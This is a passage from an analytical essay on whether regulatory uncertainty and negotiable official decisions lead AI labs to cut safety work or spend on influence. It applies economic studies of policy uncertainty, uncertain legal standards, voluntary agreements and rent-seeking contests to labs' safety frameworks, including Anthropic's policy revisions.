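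Slides for an earlier version, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), show the size of the gap in data from 1990 to 2010. In states that had not repealed restructuring, average yearly investment in new renewable plants rose from 28 megawatts before the requirement to 204 afterwards. In states that had repealed it, investment rose from 45 megawatts to 108. Restructuring was a different policy from the requirement, so the comparison reflects something like a state's reputation. However, only eight states had repealed restructuring, and they may differ from the rest in ways that statistical controls can't account for.

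The slides also support distinguishing investment that serves one rule from investment that serves several. A past repeal weakened investment to meet a state's own unmet demand for renewable power, but had no detectable effect on investment to meet demand from the wider region. A plant that can sell into neighbouring states depends less on one legislature. Similarly, a lab might invest more readily in an evaluation that would satisfy California, New York and a future federal regulator than in one that only the current White House wants.

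How governments make rules also seems to affect investment. Holburn (2012) compares renewable energy policy in Ontario and Texas. Ontario relied on ministerial directives, which let successive ministers change course repeatedly, and energy firms said in surveys that this instability was a major reason for disappointing investment. Texas wrote its standard into law, where it survived more than 25 bills to change or repeal it. Comparing two places gives only weak evidence, since wind, land and electricity prices also affect where firms build.

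### Evidence on physical investment

*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) provides the best-known estimate of the overall effect. It combines the newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty with quarterly accounts from 10,278 American firms between 1987 and 2013. A doubling of the index was associated with a drop of about 8.7 percent in firms' investment rates, according to *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016). The effect was stronger for firms whose investments were hard to reverse, as the theory predicts, and for firms that depended on government spending.

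The effect of policy uncertainty on investment lasted up to eight quarters. Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) quotes Gulen as saying that firms then invest more to make up for the delay, but that the recovery takes two to three years. In *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Karolyi writes that election cycles do not seem to explain the effect, because events such as disputes over the federal debt ceiling also move the policy uncertainty index.

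A serious weakness of these estimates is that newspapers write more about policy when the economy is doing badly, and firms also invest less then. *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty* (Akey, Julio and Liu, 2023) splits such indices into a part that recent economic conditions could explain and a part they could not. Only the first part predicted lower investment. The second had no effect in most tests and sometimes a positive one. Akey and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove uncertainty is harmless, since some of it may be linked to economic conditions. But the 8.7 percent figure could largely measure the effect of a weak economy, which makes it a poor basis for predicting what a lab will do.

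Elections offer a cleaner test because the law fixes most of their dates in advance. Baker, Baksy and colleagues (2020), in *Elections, Political Polarization, and Economic Uncertainty*, found that across 23 countries, policy uncertainty tends to rise in the months before national elections. Jens (2017), in *Political uncertainty and investment*, found that firms' investment fell by 5 percent before elections for American state governors, and by up to 15 percent among groups of firms particularly sensitive to politics.

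A study of coal power plants comes closest to the situation of a lab facing a proposed safety standard. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a rule to cut sulphur dioxide pollution in the eastern states from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas sued, arguing that it should not cover them. For more than three years, plant owners in those states were less sure than owners elsewhere that they would have to comply.

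Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared changes in pollution at plants in these three states with changes at other plants covered by the rule. The plants facing more uncertainty installed fewer scrubbers, which are expensive devices that remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. They relied more on measures they could easily stop, such as burning cleaner coal or buying pollution permits, and cut their emissions less. After the court ruled in December 2008 that Florida and Texas had to comply, plants there became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey estimates that the uncertainty raised the cost of compliance by $252 million.

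Labs can also choose reversible measures, as the plants did when they switched coal. A lab can hire an outside evaluator for a few months instead of building a testing team, or restrict a model's release instead of developing a safeguard that would make a wider release safe. It would still be doing something about safety, but perhaps less than it would under a settled rule.

The pattern of recovery may also help distinguish delay from crowding out. If a lab is waiting for a decision, its safety spending should fall most on work designed for the disputed rule, then pick up once the government decides. If lobbying is taking resources from safety, spending should fall wherever the two draw on the same staff or executives, even if their work is unrelated to the rule.

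### Why research may respond differently

Research spending may not follow physical investment. Jens found that capital investment fell before elections for governor, but Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, found that research and development spending rose around such elections. Among listed American firms between 1976 and 2013, this spending as a share of assets was on average 4.6 percent higher in election years than in other years.

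The increase in research spending was larger when a term limit barred the governor from running again, which counts against the explanation that governors raised it by boosting the economy to win votes. The published article, Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024), relies on close elections and again finds a positive effect, which is stronger in high-tech and politically sensitive industries. AI labs seem to belong to both groups, though a change of governor is a milder shock than the withdrawal of a lab's best model.

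Atanassov and his co-authors explain the increase by treating research as the first stage of a larger investment. A firm spends a little now for the chance to spend more later, and abandons the project if the news is bad. In the testing facility example, suppose the lab must spend 10 on design work today to be able to build next year for another 90. With possible values of 180 and 60, the design work has an expected gain of 0.5 × 90 / 1.1 − 10, or about 31. If the possible values were 140 and 100, with the same average, the lab would build in either case and the gain would be only about 17. Greater uncertainty makes the design work more valuable because the lab can lose no more than 10.

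*Research finds political uncertainty leads to growth, innovation* (Irwin-Gish, 2025) describes Atanassov's example of a firm considering spending $9 million on solar panel research. In a stable environment, a standard option-pricing formula values the research at $7.26 million, so the firm should not do it. If an election could change environmental policy, the value rises to $11.23 million and the research becomes worthwhile.

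Yet the main study that points the other way, *What Affects Innovation More* (Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), also uses energy research as its example. A hypothetical energy company must choose between research on solar cells and research on pumps for fracking. Each party would subsidise a different one, so the company may wait until after the election. Research here commits the company to one policy rather than cheaply keeping several possibilities open.

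Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether policy uncertainty reduces innovation, using patents from 43 countries between 1976 and 2010 and comparing each industry in each country with itself over time. Patents fell by 1.8 percent in the year after a national election. They fell by 4.6 percent after close presidential elections, but there were only 11 and the estimate is imprecise. Whether the left or the right governed made no difference to patents on average.

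The type of research changed as well. Highly cited patents fell by 2.3 percent, while the least cited showed no clear change. There was also a decline in patents that broke with a firm's earlier work, but not in those that built on it. If safety research follows the same pattern, uncertainty would harm ambitious projects most, and the loss might not show up in a lab's total safety budget.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. Patents measure research output, and a project that begins in an election year may take several years to produce a patent. But Bhattacharya and colleagues also report that research spending falls, so the difference in measures cannot fully explain the conflict. National elections may create broader uncertainty than elections for governor, and many of the 43 countries have politics and industries that differ from America's.

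It is also unclear in theory whether uncertainty delays research or speeds it up. Research spending is unusually hard to reverse because much of it goes on salaries, which a firm cannot recover if the project fails. This favours waiting. But Atanassov and colleagues also review several reasons to start early. A rival may finish first. Research takes a long time, so a late start delays the rewards if the news is good. And a firm often cannot find out how difficult a problem is without working on it. Keum (2020) notes that short-term swings in uncertainty may barely affect innovation because it takes so long to pay off.

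Delays can also do lasting damage. China's government has occasionally suspended new share listings, so companies already approved to list had to wait without knowing how long. In *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, Cong and Howell found that these companies innovated less during the delay and for years after they listed, although their physical investment recovered. They were uncertain about when they could raise money, which is a smaller problem for a lab with large cash reserves.

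The most relevant of these arguments for safety research is probably that some questions can be answered only by doing the work. A lab can't find out whether its method for detecting deception works by waiting for Washington to settle the rules. Fear of rivals is a weaker reason to start early, because a lab gains less from being first with a safety method than with a product, especially if it publishes the method. An exception is a test that might become an official standard, since the lab that develops it first will already know how to pass it. Early work on such a test could well increase while rules are unsettled, even as the same lab postpones the expensive facility needed to run it on every model.

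## How an unclear standard can make a firm more careful or less

A lab with a finished model often has to choose its safeguards before it knows what officials will accept. It could add extra protection in case they are strict, or decide that extra work is unlikely to change their decision. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed this choice for firms in general and found that uncertainty can make a firm more careful or less, even if it cares only about its average costs.

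### Why care rises and then collapses

In a simple version of the model, a firm chooses a level of care, x, at a cost of 1 per unit. An official then announces the standard, s. If x is below s, the firm pays a fixed penalty, D, however narrowly it missed. The firm therefore minimises

x + D × P(s > x),

where P(s > x) is the probability that the standard turns out to be higher than the firm's level of care.

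Let D be 100, and let s follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 10. A negative s means the official requires nothing. The standard deviation measures how unclear the standard is.

| Standard deviation | Care the firm chooses | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard known) | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.7% | 15.6 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 4.8% | 31.4 |
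| 20 | 33.5 | 12% | 45.5 |
| 35 | 27.9 | 30% | 58.4 |
| 45 | 0 | 59% | 58.8 |

With a penalty of 100, another unit of care is worth adding if it lowers the chance of a penalty by more than one percentage point. When the standard deviation is 2, an extra unit lowers that chance by about 20 points if the firm's care is near 10. The firm keeps adding care until it reaches 14.9, where another unit would lower the chance by less than one point. A wider spread makes high standards more likely, so the firm adds a larger margin of safety, until its care peaks at about 34 when the standard deviation is 24.

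But a wider spread also makes each unit less useful, because the same total probability is spread over more possible standards. A unit close to 10 lowers the chance of a penalty by only two points when the standard deviation is 20, and by less than one point when it is 45. At 45, no unit is worth its cost, so the firm does nothing and hopes for a lenient official. The firm's choice drops suddenly from about 15 units to none when the standard deviation reaches 39.6.

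How much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty, D, were 200, the firm facing a standard deviation of 45 would choose about 58 units instead of none. A lab faces a very large penalty if officials could take its best model off the market, so moderate uncertainty probably makes it more careful. The Accord has no penalty, so uncertainty about what it requires gives a lab no reason to do extra work.

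How much care a firm takes also depends on how the penalty is calculated. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), compares a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes once it falls short of the standard with one that pays only for the additional harm due to the shortfall. The first firm may take too much care or too little, while the second can err only by taking too little, because falling slightly short costs it almost nothing and so a margin of safety has little value.

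A blocked release is a fixed penalty if a lab can't sell its model after missing the standard by any amount. But if a lab that narrowly misses can usually negotiate a small repair and release the model a week later, its situation is closer to the second firm's. Negotiation can therefore weaken the incentive for extra safety work even if it takes no money or staff away from safety.

In these examples, more care always makes a penalty less likely. That may not be true if officials decide on other grounds, such as a grudge against the company. Suppose the firm facing a standard deviation of 20 learns that there is an even chance its safeguards will play no part in the decision. Each unit of care then lowers the chance of a penalty by half as much, and the firm cuts its care from 33.5 to zero. Arbitrary decisions reduce care much less when the standard is clearer. With a standard deviation of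 2, the same news would lower it only from 14.9 to 14.3.

In the example, safety work collapses without any lobbying, so a cut that follows a run of arbitrary decisions could be mistaken for crowding out, as a delay can. If a lab doubled its testing because it didn't know what officials wanted, the increase could hide some real crowding out.

Uncertainty does give firms one reason to lobby, which is to get a clear standard. At a standard deviation of 20, the firm's expected cost is 45.5, so it would rather face a known standard of 40 than an unknown one centred on 10. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and accept less favourable rules in exchange for clear ones. A lab doing this would be spending on politics to get a rule rather than special treatment.

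### Safety work to head off a law

A firm's behaviour can also affect whether there is a standard at all. If a lab's existing safeguards satisfy the public, legislators have less reason to pass a law.

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, study a polluter and a regulator who can agree on a voluntary clean-up, knowing that the legislature might otherwise impose one. The polluter accepts if the agreement costs it less than the expected cost of legislation. Such a deal is possible because a firm can often clean up more cheaply when it chooses its own methods.

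For example, suppose a safety law would cost a lab $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The lab would pay up to $40 million to remove the threat. If choosing its own methods lets it do the work for a fifth less, $40 million would cover half the work the law would require. Officials who care only about the average amount of safety work would accept anything above 40 percent of that work. The two sides could settle between 40 and 50 percent, depending on who bargains better. If the law's chance of passing fell to 10 percent, they would settle between 10 and 12.5 percent of the required work.

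*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000) looks at firms that act without any agreement. The firms first decide how much pollution to cut, and consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Because lobbying is expensive, consumers will accept somewhat smaller cuts than a law would bring, so the firms can cut just enough to keep them from lobbying.

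How much the firms voluntarily cut pollution depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If organising is so hard that consumers would never do it, the firms do nothing. As it becomes easier, they cut pollution more. If it becomes very easy, they may stop trying to satisfy consumers and fight the law instead. When the firms head off a law, both sides save what they would have spent on lobbying. Here voluntary safety work replaces political spending, which is the reverse of crowding out.

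A firm may still prefer to lobby. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the likelihood of a law as the result of a contest between polluters and environmentalists. A polluter that can make the law less likely by lobbying can offer less in a voluntary agreement. The paper still finds that agreements emerge and do more good than the law would have done.

Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals, then unregulated, to test whether the threat of regulation leads firms to clean up. American factories had to report how much of each chemical they released, and the total fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat in each state by the share of residents in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they used membership predicted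 from education, voting and other features of the state. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped.

Federal pressure may also have helped. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut these 17 chemicals voluntarily. Releases fell by 42 percent over the next three years, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that factories had to report.

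This evidence fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. Nobody collected the figures before 1987, so we can't know whether releases were already falling. Publishing the figures also embarrassed companies in front of investors. Their share prices fell on the day the first figures came out, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their releases more than others in their industries. States with many environmentalists may have had cleaner factories for other reasons, and the companies reported their own releases.

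### Did labs' commitments follow the threat of law?

If labs do safety work to head off laws, they should promise more when a law looks likely and less when the threat fades. Their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what safeguards it will add as its models improve, offer a rough test of this. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

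The revisions that Anthropic (2026) lists on its website make it possible to compare its promises with the politics of the time.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy | Threat of law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, which implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind | Rising: President Biden issued his order on AI standards later that year |
| October 2024 | More flexible requirements, with full testing every six months instead of three | Lower in California, whose governor had vetoed a frontier AI safety bill two weeks earlier |
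| March 2025 | New threshold for help with developing weapons | Lower: President Trump had repealed Biden's order in January |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Little changed |
| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; new public risk reports and safety goals | Mixed: Trump had ordered challenges to state AI laws, but California's SB 53 required risk reports |
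| April 2026 | An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request outside review of risk reports | Little changed |

The pattern fits the theory only partly. Anthropic loosened its policy in October 2024 and February 2026, soon after some threats of regulation had faded. But it added a threshold soon after Trump repealed Biden's order. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard but also introduced stronger safeguards against misuse of its models. Companies take months to rewrite such policies, so a change that follows a political event may have begun well before it.

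The most important case is the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did, although an escape clause let it do less if they failed to match it. The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

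Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one lab paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe, or if every competitor close to the frontier has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

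Firms face a similar problem in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Each would like the others to do the work that prevents a law, so firms that cannot coordinate do less of it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that some firms will take part even though others free-ride. Anthropic goes further, arguing that acting alone could make the world less safe as well as cost the company money.

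Fading hopes for regulation may have influenced the revision, but Holden Karnofsky, who led it, says they were not the main cause. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says it had been clear for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design. He has an interest in making the revision look principled, but he also describes flaws that embarrass the company.

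One flaw was that declaring a model dangerous could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Another flaw was that the next level of safeguards looked both vague and unattainable. Staff had worked urgently towards the previous level, which was difficult but achievable, and they lost that urgency. This is similar to the collapse in Craswell and Calfee's model, though here the company had set its own standard.

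Karnofsky also gives a motive for the original policy that is the opposite of pre-emption. He wanted labs to try out safeguards so that governments could later require them. To some extent this happened. Anthropic's policy did not prevent legislation in California, New York or the European Union, and Williams and Freund report that the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act.

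Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic faces a collective problem, but argue that the company should respond by campaigning harder for regulation. They also point out that the revision did not lower any safeguard already in place. It therefore weakened promises about future safety work, but shows no sign of an immediate cut in spending.

OpenAI's recent changes suggest that accidents and new abilities can matter as much as the threat of law. It began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been breached, and OpenAI had found that its Astra model was close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for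 frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain frontier training runs. The Accord followed a day later. OpenAI had reason to fear both another accident and new rules, so we cannot tell from the timing which fear prompted the changes.

### Safety work for show

Labs that want to satisfy outsiders may choose work that looks impressive over work that reduces risk. Maxwell and colleagues quote an environmental campaigner who called many corporate green measures "superficial" and some "downright diversionary". AI labs could easily do the same. Anthropic, for example, sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

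A framework can also reveal little about the team responsible for it. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a month before the company began rewriting the rules. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Even sincere staff can end up working on the wrong things. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's public commitment to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, drew attention away from duller improvements to its general security. He writes that people who think a safety requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

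But public promises have also produced useful work. Anthropic committed to making its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the pressure to meet that commitment was a large part of why its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for such requests. Getting the filters to work in Anthropic's products required help from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, although he is unsure it was worth all the effort.

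His account is one insider's judgment, but it is a reasonable reply to the objection. Safety work done for political reasons can still make models safer, and outside reviewers can check some of the results. The objection is more convincing about how labs divide their safety budgets, because tests aimed at officials can displace more useful research even when total safety spending rises.

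## Why negotiable decisions draw firms into spending on influence

The claim's second step is that a lab gains more from influence when officials are willing to bargain. Economists have studied this incentive since the 1960s, mostly in work on tariffs and import licences, and call the resulting behaviour rent-seeking. A rent is income above what a resource could earn elsewhere, such as the extra profit of a company that holds the only licence to import a product. Rent-seeking means spending resources to win such income through a favourable decision rather than by producing something of value.

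### Where the idea comes from

Gordon Tullock set out the argument in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). Economists had estimated that tariffs and monopolies cost society surprisingly little. In a table that Tullock reprinted decades later, most of these losses are below 0.2 percent of national income. The estimates counted the loss from purchases that high prices prevented, but left out the protected company's extra profit because consumers lost exactly what the company gained.

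Tullock objected that people use up real resources pursuing such transfers. A burglar who steals a radio only moves it from one house to another, but the burglar's time and the neighbours' new locks are costs to society. In *The economic theory of rent seeking*, Tollison (2012) states the general principle that a transfer becomes a social cost when people spend effort to capture it.

Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* gave rent-seeking its name and describes how companies compete for import licences. If a government hands out licences in proportion to factory capacity, companies build factories they don't need. If it divides them in proportion to applications, too many small importers enter the business. If officials decide each case, companies spend money to improve their chances by travelling to the capital or moving there, hiring officials' relatives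 or retired officials, or paying bribes.

Fixed rules can cause waste too. If licences are allocated by factory capacity, firms may build plants that sit idle just to win a licence. Safety tests that a lab runs for show are similar, although some of them could still find dangerous behaviour, whereas a trip to the capital to seek a licence has no other use.

Krueger estimated that rents in India came to 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, about 70 percent of them from import licences. In Turkey, import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of national output in 1968. These figures measure what the licences were worth to their holders, not necessarily what companies spent to get them. Krueger treats the two as equal by assuming that people keep competing for licences until doing so pays no better than other work. Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry that Krueger did not try to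 estimate how much of the rents this competition used up.

Krueger's model assumes that people can only farm, distribute imports or chase licences. The limit on imports fixes the number of distributors, so everyone who chases a licence must have left farming. A real company has more choices, so the theory doesn't imply that a lab would take the money it spends on influence from safety research.

Krueger argues that when governments ration something valuable, open competition for it wastes resources, but limiting the competition to a few companies looks like favouritism. The White House limited competition over its vetting framework to a few labs. This may have reduced the number of labs bargaining over the framework, but it gave the others a reason to spend on being included.

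### A contest for a prize

Tullock's later model, from 1980, predicts how much each firm will spend. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, presents it in a general form. Suppose *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*. Firm *i* spends *Gᵢ*, and its chance of winning is

*pᵢ* = *Gᵢ*ʳ / (*G₁*ʳ + *G₂*ʳ + … + *Gₙ*ʳ).

The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending affects the result. If *r* is 1, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending, and if *r* is 0, every firm has the same chance whatever it spends. Each firm pays whether it wins or loses.

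A firm wants to maximise its expected prize minus its spending, *pᵢV* − *Gᵢ*. It therefore spends until one more dollar would raise the expected prize by exactly one dollar. When *n* identical firms each spend *G*, an extra dollar from one of them raises its expected prize by *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*²*G*). Setting this equal to 1 gives

*G* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*².

If five labs compete for a $10 billion prize, such as an exclusive government contract, and *r* equals 1, each spends 4/25 of the prize, or $1.6 billion. Together they spend $8 billion, or 80 percent of the prize. Each has a 20 percent chance of winning, worth $2 billion, so after subtracting its spending it expects to gain $400 million. If officials drew lots instead and no lab spent anything, each would have the same chance of winning and expect to gain the full $2 billion.

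The labs would all do better if they agreed to spend less, but the agreement would be hard to keep. Suppose each lab promises to spend only $100 million, for an expected gain of $1.9 billion each. A lab that broke the promise and spent $1.6 billion would have an 80 percent chance of winning, and its expected gain would rise to $6.4 billion.

When more labs compete, each spends less but their total spending rises. Two labs would spend $2.5 billion each, for a total of $5 billion, or half the prize. Ten would spend $900 million each, for a total of $9 billion, or 90 percent of the prize.

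### How discretion affects the contest

Discretion can raise both *r*, the effect of spending, and *V*, the value of winning. The table shows the effect of *r* when five labs compete for $10 billion. Its second column gives a lab's chance of winning if it spends twice as much as each rival.

| *r* | Chance for a lab that spends double | Each lab's spending when all are equal | Share of the prize used up |
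|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 21% | $160 million | 8% |
| 0.5 | 26% | $800 million | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | $1.6 billion | 80% |
| 1.25 | 37% | $2 billion | 100% |

*r* is close to zero when officials strictly apply a published standard, or when a minister could grant exceptions but never does. It rises when an official decides alone, has no written criteria to follow and listens to whoever gets a meeting.

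The prize, *V*, is how much more a good decision is worth to the lab than a bad one, and it can be much less than the value of the lab's model. If a 30-day delay costs a lab $20 million a day, avoiding it is worth $600 million. If officials can take the model off the market indefinitely, a good decision is worth far more.

Case-by-case decisions also let a lab win something for itself alone. Suppose instead that a rule for the whole industry is worth $10 billion to each of the five labs, and that a group of opponents would gain $10 billion by blocking it. Each lab counts only its own benefit when it decides whether to spend another dollar, and hopes the others will pay. In Corchón's model of contests between groups, with *r* at 1 and a constant cost of effort, the five labs together would spend $2.5 billion, the same as one lab facing the opponents alone. The labs would spend more than three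 times as much competing with each other for a $10 billion favour as they would campaigning for a rule worth $50 billion to them in total.

The contest model also supports the earlier point that unpredictability alone gives a lab little reason to lobby. Suppose two labs compete for $10 billion, again with *r* at 1. If the official has no preference between them, each spends $2.5 billion. If the official favours one lab enough that it would win nine times out of ten with equal spending, each spends only $900 million, because money is unlikely to change the result. If the preference is equally strong but neither lab knows which of them is the favourite, the decision is much harder to predict, yet each still spends $900 million.

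Contests are not always wasteful. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from contests that produce something useful, such as a competition in research. If officials favour the lab with the best safeguards, the labs have the same incentive to compete, but the contest raises safety spending because the $8 billion in the example goes into safeguards.

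### Why companies don't spend more

Actual spending on influence looks tiny compared with these predictions. Registered federal lobbying in the United States costs a few billion dollars a year, while the federal government spends several trillion and its regulations affect much of the economy. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder pointed out this kind of gap in 2003. According to Henderson, Tullock himself tentatively maintained in 1993 that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large.

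Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. If each of five labs spent that much in pursuit of a $10 billion prize, *r* in the model would have to be about 0.0125. A lab that doubled its spending would then raise its chance of winning from 20 percent to 20.1 percent. If *r* were 1, the same spending would imply a prize of only $125 million.

One explanation for the gap is that *r* is tiny. Officials have their own convictions, they answer to voters and superiors, and the law forbids them to sell decisions. A company's money may get it a hearing and little else. If so, labs would have little reason to spend more on influence even if officials had complete freedom to decide cases, and the second step of the claim would be false.

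Free riding could explain part of the gap. Many government decisions affect whole industries, and each company would rather let others pay for the campaign. This explanation is less reassuring for anyone worried about crowding out, because it stops applying once officials decide company by company.

Many companies may also stay out because they expect to lose. In Corchón's model of unequal rivals, if four labs each value a prize at $10 billion and *r* is 1, a fifth lab that values it at less than $7.5 billion will spend nothing. The other four already spend so much that its first dollar would return less than a dollar. This helps explain why small companies don't lobby, but not why large ones spend so little.

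Another possibility is that companies seek influence in ways that lobbying records don't capture. The records would mostly omit Krueger's examples of travel, relocation and jobs for former officials, as well as the hours executives spend with officials. Hillman and Long write in *Rent Seeking* that a shortage of data makes the losses hard to measure directly, and that people deny any rent-seeking took place. They too conclude that the losses are smaller in high-income democracies.

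Companies can also offer a concession that they owe only if the government approves their request. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, the losers pay as much as the winners, which is why total spending is so large. Nvidia's deal to share revenue from chip sales to China was a conditional offer of this kind, since the government's share came out of sales that the licences made possible. The price was high, but it would not appear in any lobbying record. It was also a transfer to the government, so it used up few real resources.

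The last two explanations seem the most plausible for decisions about releasing a model. A handful of officials decide, and they can be reached by telephone and can ask for changes that have nothing to do with donations. If so, a lab would get a favourable decision mainly by using senior people's time and making concessions, and little of this would show up in its lobbying budget.

### Paying to avoid a threat

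In Tullock's contest, firms pay to gain something. Fred McChesney, a scholar of law and economics, argued in 1987 that firms also pay to keep what they already have. In what he called rent extraction, a politician can propose a damaging tax or regulation and then drop it once the affected companies have offered enough support.

The politician has reason to carry out the threat only if companies don't pay, so a successful threat produces no new rule. An observer looking for favours in return for the money would find none. This makes the theory hard to test. A politician may abandon a bill because companies paid or because they pointed out that it was a bad bill, and the public record can look the same in both cases.

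The polluters in Segerson and Miceli's model also respond to a threat, but they do so by reducing pollution, because that is what their regulator wants. The theory of rent extraction therefore supports the crowding-out claim only where officials use threats to get money or loyalty instead of safer AI models.

Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, model officials who can adjust red tape for each firm. The official first chooses how much red tape to impose, and the firm then decides how large a bribe to pay to reduce it. To get the largest possible bribe, the official imposes as much red tape as the firm will tolerate without leaving.

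In the model, the firms that pay the largest bribes face the most trouble, even after paying. This contradicts the common argument that bribes help business by cutting through bureaucracy. A larger bribe does reduce the trouble a firm faces from a given amount of red tape, but officials create more trouble for firms that will put up with more, and the bribe only partly offsets the increase. A lab with large cash reserves that couldn't move elsewhere would be an attractive target for such an official.

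Kaufmann and Wei tested the prediction with surveys of company managers. One survey, covering 2,827 firms in 58 countries, asked managers to rate the extent of irregular payments and the time senior managers spent dealing with the bureaucracy, each on a scale of one to seven. A corruption rating one point worse was associated with a time rating 0.33 points higher, or 0.27 points higher among firms in the same country. The midpoint of the time scale represented about 30 percent of managers' time, which is a serious burden.

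The comparison within countries rules out the explanation that some countries have both more corruption and more paperwork. But it doesn't show that bribes cause delay. A firm with a complicated business may need more permits, and so face more requests for bribes and more meetings. A frustrated manager may give bad ratings on every question. The survey also asked about irregular payments in general, so Kaufmann and Wei had to assume that a manager's answer reflected the firm's own experience.

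The study also does not measure displacement. Time managers spend with officials is unavailable for other work, but the survey did not ask what they would otherwise have done. The study does cast doubt on the idea that paying officials saves a company time. If that finding carried over from bribery to legal influence, a lab that gave officials more of what they wanted could end up spending more time with them.

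### What companies do when political risk rises

The best evidence on lobbying comes from American companies' quarterly calls with investors. In *Firm-Level Political Risk*, Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019) collected transcripts of 178,173 such calls by 7,357 firms to measure the political risk facing each firm, which a newspaper index for the whole economy cannot do.

They first built a list of two-word phrases typical of political language by comparing a textbook on American politics and political news stories with non-political material, such as an accounting textbook. A computer then counted how often these phrases appeared close to words such as "risk" or "uncertainty", gave more weight to the most typical phrases, and divided the total by the length of the call. The result is roughly the share of the conversation that concerns political risk.

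Almost 92 percent of the variation in this measure was either between firms in the same industry at the same time or from changes within a firm that its industry did not share. Measurement error accounts for some of that, but the transcripts also show risks specific to individual firms. One energy company worried about mercury rules because it ran old coal furnaces, and its executives hoped Congress would take up health care reform because that would leave less time for a climate bill.

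The table shows what tended to happen when a firm's political risk was one standard deviation higher, controlling for its size, its industry and the date.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Lobbying expenditure | 18.6% higher |
| Campaign donations | 8.7% higher |
| Number of politicians receiving donations | 17% higher |
| Growth in employment | 0.77 percentage points lower |
| Investment as a share of capital | 0.16 percentage points lower |

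Firms with more political risk were also more likely to give similar amounts to Democrats and Republicans, which suggests they wanted allies in office whoever won. Other kinds of risk were also associated with lower investment, but not with more lobbying or donations. We would expect this difference if firms lobby because politicians can do something about political risk.

Hassan and colleagues do not interpret these associations as causal. Something else might both worry a firm and lead it to lobby, or a firm that already lobbies might have more to explain to investors. The researchers tried to narrow these possibilities in several ways. Firms that discussed the risks of one topic, such as health care, became more likely to lobby on that topic in the next quarter, by about 11 percent of the average probability. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same firm and topic, the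 increase shrank to about a tenth of that size.

Past political risk predicted a firm's lobbying better than future risk did, which gives slightly more support to the view that risk causes lobbying. But the estimates were close together, and firms that lobby in one quarter usually lobby in the next.

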